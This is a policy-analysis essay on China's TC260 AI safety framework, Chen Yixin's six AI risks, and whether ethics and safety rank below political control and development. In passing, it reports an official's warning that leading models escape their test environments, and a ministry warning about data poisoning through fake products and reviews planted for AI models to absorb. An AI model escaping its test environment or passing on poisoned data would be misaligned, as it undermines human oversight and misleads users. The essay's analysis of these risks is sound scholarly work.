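A comparison with Germany could test how much the word itself matters. The German word *Sicherheit* covers both safety and security, much as 安全 does, but German researchers can criticise official priorities openly. If they divide into camps as the Americans did, a shared word can't be enough to hold ethics and safety together. If they don't, there would be less need to explain the Chinese pattern by censorship or TC260's list.

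On current evidence, other causes explain the lack of an open divide between ethics and safety better than the list does, mainly because the 2021 norms came before it. The evidence is much weaker for ruling out hidden disagreement, since almost all of it comes from documents that officials approved or researchers chose to sign.

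## Are ethics and safety both subordinate to state priorities?

TC260's list includes several risks to the Chinese state, and control of political content has usually come before both ethics and safety in China's binding rules. But "subordinate" can mean that the state's interests appear on the list, that they take priority when aims conflict, or that they determine which harms officials and experts can name. One of these can be true without the others. A hospital's list of risks will probably include damage to its reputation, but that doesn't prove the hospital would hide a dangerous drug to protect its reputation.

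### The state's interests on the list

Five entries in version 1.0 of TC260's framework concern the state or the social order at least as much as any injured person:

| Entry | Danger | Who or what could suffer |
|---|---|---|
| Content, 3.2.1(a) | AI output that threatens "ideological security" | The Communist Party's political authority, as well as citizens |
| Information cocoons, 3.2.3(a) | Services that analyse users and give them matching content | Users, and perhaps officials who want to guide opinion |
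| Cognitive warfare, 3.2.3(b) | Fake news and social media bots that interfere in a country's affairs | Governments and the public |
| Social order, 3.2.4(b) | Changed views on employment, fertility and education | The "traditional social order" |
| Supply chains, 3.1.3(c) | Foreign restrictions on chips, software and tools | Chinese industry |

TC260 writes in the entry on content that false information, discrimination and privacy leaks can threaten citizens' lives and property, national security and ideological security, which means the protection of official political doctrine from rival ideas. TC260 therefore treats discrimination partly as a danger to the state. For example, an insulting answer about an ethnic minority wrongs the people it describes, and officials may also fear that it will cause unrest.

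The entry on cognitive warfare comes almost directly from Chinese diplomacy. In the Chinese text of the 2023 Global AI Governance Initiative, the government opposes using AI to manipulate opinion, spread false information and interfere in other countries' internal affairs, social systems and social order. TC260 rewrote this demand as a risk. Taken literally, the entry protects every country, so it would also cover a Chinese campaign to sway a foreign election. TC260 pairs it with three technical countermeasures, more than any other application risk, while runaway AI has one. That is only weak evidence of priorities, because many risks and measures in the table are poorly matched.

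The entry on information cocoons is harder to classify. It mostly concerns users, and many Western critics of social media have the same worry about personalised services. But TC260 also mentions services that analyse "mainstream public awareness over a certain period", which suggests some unease about companies knowing the public mood.

The entry on social order is much more clearly about the state's preferences. Suppose a woman talks to a chatbot about her career and decides not to have children. She may be happy with her decision even if a government worried about an ageing population is not. TC260 doesn't explain why a change in traditional views is a harm or who suffers it.

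TC260 applies different standards to foreign and domestic export controls. In its entry on supply chain risk, it accuses "certain countries" of maliciously disrupting the AI supply chain with export restrictions. But in paragraph 4.1.2(f), it tells developers who supply models abroad to comply with export control requirements, presumably including China's own. In version 3.0, TC260 extended the supply chain entry to cover "technology monopoly" and the loss of foreign services.

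In the opening principles of the 2024 version, TC260 listed eleven aims, including putting innovation first, safeguarding "national sovereignty, security and development interests", and protecting the rights of citizens and organisations. The equivalent paragraph in 2026 still puts innovation first but omits the aims on sovereignty and citizens' rights. Principle 1.1 still promises action on harm to the public's rights and to national security.

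Sovereignty seems to have moved to another part of the document. OhmyNews reports that the 2026 appendix on trustworthy AI includes respect for national sovereignty and a right not to be forced to take sides, which probably refers to countries that want to use both American and Chinese technology. In the 2023 initiative, respect for sovereignty means companies selling AI abroad must obey local law. This would help China apply its censorship rules to a foreign chatbot, but it would equally help another country apply a strict privacy law to a Chinese one.

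### Which interests win when aims conflict?

Sheehan and Singer call control of politically sensitive content the "core driver" of China's binding AI rules. Privacy, discrimination and effects on workers have had a supplementary role, and they don't expect the emphasis on content to change. But being the main reason for the rules doesn't mean that content control overrides these other concerns. A ban on political rumours, for example, doesn't usually require a company to leak data or discriminate against anyone.

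Some aims conflict, however. Suppose a student asks a chatbot about a political event that officials don't want people to discuss. An accurate answer would satisfy TC260's demand for truthful output but could threaten ideological security. China's main chatbot test requires models to refuse questions on prohibited political subjects, so the chatbot would probably refuse rather than answer accurately.

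The few conflicts with visible results don't all favour political control, because development is also a state priority:

| Conflict | What has come first so far | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Launching chatbots or finishing rules on their content and data | The rules | Companies delayed launches for months in 2023 |
| Accurate answers or official ideology | Official ideology | The main chatbot test requires political refusals |
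| Open models or protection from misuse | Development | TC260 warns about removable safeguards, but the entry sets no condition for release |
| AI in every industry or protection of jobs | Development | The government promotes adoption now, while much of its help for workers is still in preparation |
| More capable models or reliable human control | Development | TC260's entries name no test result that should stop a developer |

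The last three rows rely partly on the absence of rules, which may only mean that officials haven't finished writing them. Still, the table suggests that the state has separate interests, which don't always rank above ethics and safety. Content control can delay AI development, but the risks of lost jobs and loss of control over AI have not yet done so.

### Chen Yixin's six risks

China's state security minister, Chen Yixin, published an article on AI risks in the magazine 中国网信 on 13 September 2026, the day before TC260 released version 3.0. According to Caixin's *国安部长陈一新撰文谈人工智能治理* (2026), Chen called for work on AI risks to follow the "holistic national security concept", Xi Jinping's doctrine that national security includes the economy, technology, culture and many other areas as well as defence.

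經濟通 lists Chen's six risks in this order:

1. Harm to political security, as hostile forces use deepfakes, AI-generated text and bots to spread rumours and stir up conflict
2. More powerful cyberattacks, with Anthropic's Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber as examples
3. Large leaks of data, as Chinese users put sensitive information into foreign AI products
4. Unequal technological development, which he blames on countries that use export controls, closed models and control of industry standards
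5. Damage to the system of social governance
6. A fundamental change in warfare

Bias appears only in the fifth risk. Chen warns that opaque algorithms and poisoned data may amplify social bias, that misuse of personal information may cause a crisis of trust among users, and that automated decisions make it hard to assign responsibility. 香港01's *國安部長撰文列舉AI「6大風險」 包括影響政治安全及大規模洩密* reports that he also sees law and ethical principles falling behind the technology.

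The order alone doesn't prove that Chen ranks bias below political security, because war comes last and a state security minister is unlikely to think it the least important. His wording is better evidence, because he describes the misuse of personal information by its effect on trust and doesn't mention the person whose medical records became public. A government could solve the problem he describes by persuading people to trust a system that still treated them badly.

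None of Chen's six headings is about AI escaping human control or helping terrorists make biological weapons, so the main concerns of AI safety researchers are even less prominent on this list than bias. That is surprising if the state has simply adopted safety and neglected ethics, as version 3.0's attention to loss of control might suggest.

Chen's job partly explains his choices, because his ministry deals with spies and political threats. Less than two weeks earlier, Wang Lihong of the CAC had warned about leading models that escape their test environments. Chen's article therefore shows how one very powerful ministry sees AI, but not necessarily how the whole government ranks its priorities.

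The ministry ranked harms in a similar order in April 2026, when it warned about data poisoning. 聯合新聞網's *陸國安部警惕「AI投毒」 實施意識形態滲透*, a Taiwanese news report, shows that many of the ministry's examples were commercial, such as invented products and fake reviews planted online for AI models to pick up. Yet the ministry listed damage to political and ideological security first, then damage to national data, and finally harm to people who buy a bad medicine or lose money. The order doesn't follow how often each harm occurs.

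Brian Tse said in The Standard that Chinese and American experts differ mainly in framing and priorities, which is a milder interpretation. Chen's second risk is an example of different framing. Many American researchers also worry about models that can find and exploit software flaws, but Chen presents the danger as American models threatening Chinese infrastructure.

Tse's view fits the Framework's list of risks better than the rules. Two governments can name the same dangers and still protect people very differently if one tests for political dissent and the other doesn't. Tse was also speaking about experts, who may agree with one another more than with their own ministers.

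### Harms from the state's own use of AI

To see whether the state's interests limit which harms TC260 can name, it helps to look for harms that the state itself might cause. Version 1.0 contains some relevant safeguards but has no entry on surveillance, policing or censorship by the state:

| Subject | What version 1.0 contains | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Surveillance | Warnings about collecting data without consent, profiling users and sorting people into groups | Any mention of surveillance by police or other agencies |
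| Face recognition | A warning that realistic fake images can fool it | False matches, and tracking people who have done nothing wrong |
| Policing | Warnings about criminals who use AI | Use of AI by police, prosecutors or courts |
| Censorship | Warnings about illegal or harmful output | Lawful speech that a filter blocks, and political information that a model withholds |
| Government as a user | Audits, human control and limits on relying on AI decisions | Publication of the results, and appeals by people affected |
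| Military use | Warnings about non-experts who use AI to make weapons | Use of AI by armed forces |

In version 3.0, TC260's principles and its entries on models, data, agents and robots don't mention surveillance, policing or censorship by the state either.

Suppose a city's police use AI cameras to find people who attended a protest. If the system mistakes a passer-by for a protester, version 1.0 offers several ways to object. The error may come from biased or badly labelled training data. A police officer who followed TC260's advice to government departments on audits and human control might well notice the error.

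But if the system correctly identifies someone who attended a peaceful protest, none of the 26 risks clearly applies. The model is accurate, a person checked the result, and the police kept control throughout. TC260's entry on discriminatory sorting comes closest, but an official could deny that arresting the protester was discrimination. The framework is therefore much more useful for identifying the state's mistakes than for questioning its aims.

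The treatment of censorship is similar. In version 3.0, TC260 criticises the safety mechanisms of closed models because their rules are opaque, users can't adjust them and they are poor at judging context. A user who is refused an answer to a harmless historical question could make the same complaint. But TC260 blames the company that designed the mechanism and doesn't mention that the state requires companies to block certain political content.

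The omission matters because the Chinese state has unusual power over digital technology. The Carnegie Endowment's *Envisioning a Global Regime Complex to Govern Artificial Intelligence* (2024) describes the country's approach to internet governance as "state-driven", with extensive censorship and surveillance capabilities, and contrasts it with a market-driven American approach and a rights-based European one. A list of AI risks in such a country is incomplete if it covers companies profiling their customers but omits police profiling of a city's residents.

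TC260's limited powers don't explain why it doesn't name the risk. It writes cybersecurity standards, mostly for companies, and has no authority over the police or the army, which can explain why it doesn't order police to do anything. But it also writes about birth rates, foreign trade policy and a new institution within the United Nations framework, none of which it has authority over.

The omission of military AI is especially revealing because the government has named that danger elsewhere. In the 2023 initiative, it calls on all countries, especially major powers, to develop and use military AI cautiously and responsibly. TC260 wrote version 1.0 to implement this initiative but left out military AI. A civilian committee may have thought it inappropriate to write about the military, and other civilian AI rules have similar gaps. The EU's AI Act, for example, exempts military and national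 security uses, although it restricts face recognition by police.

The OECD's *AI principles*, an international standard first adopted in 2019, call for action against misinformation "while respecting freedom of expression", and for ways for people harmed by an AI system to challenge its output. Governments that accept the principles can still break them, but critics of censorship can cite this wording to argue that a measure against misinformation has gone too far. Version 1.0 of China's framework contains no equivalent.

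The evidence supports only the claim that a committee supervised by the CAC has produced a very broad list in which the state appears mainly as a regulator, a victim or a careless user. The lack of entries on surveillance or censorship doesn't prove that officials removed them. The drafters may never have proposed them, either because they saw no problem or because they knew the entries would be rejected. Other Chinese laws may also limit particular uses of AI by the state.

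### Do other governments do the same?

One reply is that every government ranks risks by its own interests. The United States provides good evidence for this. *Paris AI Summit misses opportunity for global AI governance* (Tasioulas, Cofone and Green, 2025) describes how Vice-President JD Vance presented American AI policy mainly as a way to advance national interests. Vance also wanted AI to be "free from ideological bias", so concern about the political content of AI isn't unique to China. The United States and Britain refused to sign the Paris summit's declaration, which reflected concerns about human rights, sustainability and the future of work.

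ETV Bharat reports that in September 2026 President Donald Trump called concern about AI a "scam" and wrote, "Whoever wins AI, wins!" The Chinese Foreign Ministry's promise to stop AI from "getting out of control" sounds cautious by comparison.

This reply is a good answer to the idea that only China puts national interests first, but it is weaker on the question of which harms people can name. The same report describes American researchers and company leaders who publicly warned about catastrophe while their president dismissed the danger. Americans can also criticise their own police's use of AI. Such criticism may fail to change policy, but it keeps the harm on the public agenda.

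A second reply is that state backing can help both ethics and safety, partly by quickly turning guidance into binding standards. Sheehan and Singer also say one of the party's fears is AI escaping "human—and therefore the party's—control". If they are right, the party has a selfish reason to support research on controlling AI, and that research could also protect everyone else.

The state's self-interest supports work on bias less reliably. Officials have a reason to prevent a chatbot from insulting an ethnic group, because the insult might cause unrest. They have less reason to examine a security system that wrongly singles out members of the same group, especially if the people affected can't complain in public. An alliance between ethics researchers and the state might therefore do more to reduce offensive language than unfair treatment by officials.

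Principle 1.5 in version 3.0 of the framework calls for AI to remain under human control, but doesn't specify which humans. An AI system that always obeyed a small group of officials would satisfy the principle. Such a system wouldn't seize power on its own, but it would make it easier for those officials to stay in power.

Supporters of the framework can also point to its language on users' rights. The 2023 initiative goes further by making social security and respect for "human rights and interests" (人类权益) preconditions for developing AI. A lawyer or researcher can quote the government's promise when asking for better protection. But TC260 limits users' rights to those "stipulated by laws and regulations", so the state that might violate a right also decides how far that right extends.

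### What do Chinese scholars argue?

Some Chinese scholars openly defend state leadership on AI safety. Zhang Shuyan and Chen Zhimin of Fudan University make one of the clearest arguments for it in *"主权人工智能"在"全球南方"的兴起及中国的合作应对* (2026), an article on "sovereign AI" in developing countries. They argue that the state needs to take the lead on AI security because AI changes quickly and may become uncontrollable, and that it must also coordinate security across many fields because AI has so many uses. They see state leadership as part of the solution to loss of control.

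This argument has some force, since a company that profits from a model can't be trusted to restrain itself and most individuals have no power to restrain it. But it shows only that somebody with authority must supervise AI. An independent regulator or a court might do some of this supervision, and either could also restrain the government.

Liu Shiqiang and Xu Huiyuan, of a school of Marxism in Chengdu, present China's AI policy as an application of Xi Jinping's Global Security Initiative in *推进全球人工智能安全治理的中国方案及战略实践* (2025). Their account centres on security that is common, comprehensive, cooperative and sustainable. TC260 uses the same four adjectives in its opening principles, so their reading has a clear basis in the text.

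A commentary by Zhang Xin for the Chinese news site Huanqiu, *如何牢牢掌握AI治理主动权*, comes closest to describing ethics and safety as subordinate in the same way. Zhang lists biased algorithms, privacy leaks, lost jobs and loss of control together, then warns that they could disrupt economic and social order and even threaten national security. That warning gives the state a reason to act on all of these risks, but less reason to help a person whose mistreatment threatens nobody else.

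Other Chinese writers start from people rather than the state, including the Fudan ethicists who wrote about superintelligence, Wang Yan and Wu Yijun in Boston, and Hong Yanqing. Their concerns don't depend on state security, but none of them directly challenges the state's right to set priorities. The Chinese debate is therefore lopsided, with some scholars defending the state's leading role and others mostly avoiding the question.

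### Does development outrank security?

TC260 gives three apparently different answers in one sentence of version 3.0: development and 安全 deserve equal weight, innovation is the "first priority", and preventing risk is the starting point and ultimate aim. The call for equal weight predates the framework and appears in 中国网信网's *Global AI Governance Initiative* (2023).

These statements are consistent if development is the goal and security is a minimum condition, just as a car company tries to sell as many cars as it can but may not sell any without brakes. In principle 1.1, TC260 encourages innovation but promises to hold the "bottom line" on 安全. *AI roadmap key to staving off challenges* (Ma, 2025) reports that Luo Laijun of a national business federation similarly called innovation the "primary driver" and security the "nonnegotiable baseline".

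Chinese legal scholars have tried to reconcile security and development in more abstract terms. One contribution to *人工智能法：必要性与可行性* (2024), a symposium by Yang Jianjun and colleagues, calls them a "dialectical unity", meaning roughly that each needs the other, and says that giving them equal weight should be the core aim of a future AI law. The two often do need each other, because people won't use an AI doctor that keeps making dangerous mistakes. But this doesn't help a regulator decide whether to delay a profitable model for six months of tests.

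Officials usually emphasise development when they describe their plans:

- In April 2025, Xi Jinping told the Politburo, the party's senior leadership body, that China should rely on itself and put practical applications first. According to Xinhua's *Xi urges promoting healthy, orderly development of AI* (2025), he also wanted AI to develop in a "beneficial, safe and fair direction".
- Wu Dong, the CAC's chief engineer, said that China would continue to prioritise AI development from 2026 to 2030, as reported by Li (2025), in *Governance, tech key to healthy AI*. His remark is notable because he works for the main regulator.
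- The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology wrote in January 2026 that a "safety core" should sit inside the "development flywheel". The flywheel is a cycle in which innovation leads to new uses of AI, which in turn encourage more innovation.

In principle 1.2 of version 3.0, TC260 writes that preventing risk effectively will better support innovation. This makes risk prevention partly a means to development. The argument is a practical way to persuade companies, but it gives them little reason to prevent harms that cost them nothing.

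Regulatory sandboxes are an example of the same priority. In 央广网's report, Li Yangchun praised them for giving innovators room to make and correct mistakes. OhmyNews reports that version 3.0 includes conditions under which companies in a sandbox can avoid liability. An exemption from fines alone could help companies report problems honestly, but if the exemption also covers compensation, people injured by a company will have to bear their own losses.

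Sheehan and Singer conclude that China weighs development more heavily than risk in both words and practice. That is probably right for most risks, but political content is an exception. Officials were willing to wait for the generative AI rules in 2023, and companies must still prepare their models for tests on prohibited subjects. Nobody has yet set a minimum that a model must meet on the loss of human control, so the "bottom line" there can't do much to stop development.

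Development outranks many ethical and safety concerns, but not political security. In practice, political control likely comes first, then development. The state probably addresses discrimination, privacy and loss of control when doing so supports those aims or barely hinders them. This order is an inference from a few cases, and it could change quickly. For example, the mandatory standard for agents might require companies to delay profitable products until they pass tests of human control.

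The word 安全 also makes development harder to challenge. TC260 counts foreign export controls as an inherent security risk, and Chen Yixin includes technological inequality among his six dangers, so falling behind the United States becomes a security problem too. When a researcher cites 安全 as a reason to slow the development of powerful models, an official may cite it as a reason to speed development up. Workers and people facing discrimination have an even harder case to make, because the harms they suffer rarely affect China's position against its rivals.

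*Balancing AI Innovation and Security in China* (Yao, 2025) describes the country's objective as seizing the opportunities of rapid progress while guarding against "unchecked development". Most people in the Western ethics and safety camps could accept that objective. They would disagree with Chinese officials, and often with each other, about who should oversee development and harm to whom would justify stopping it.
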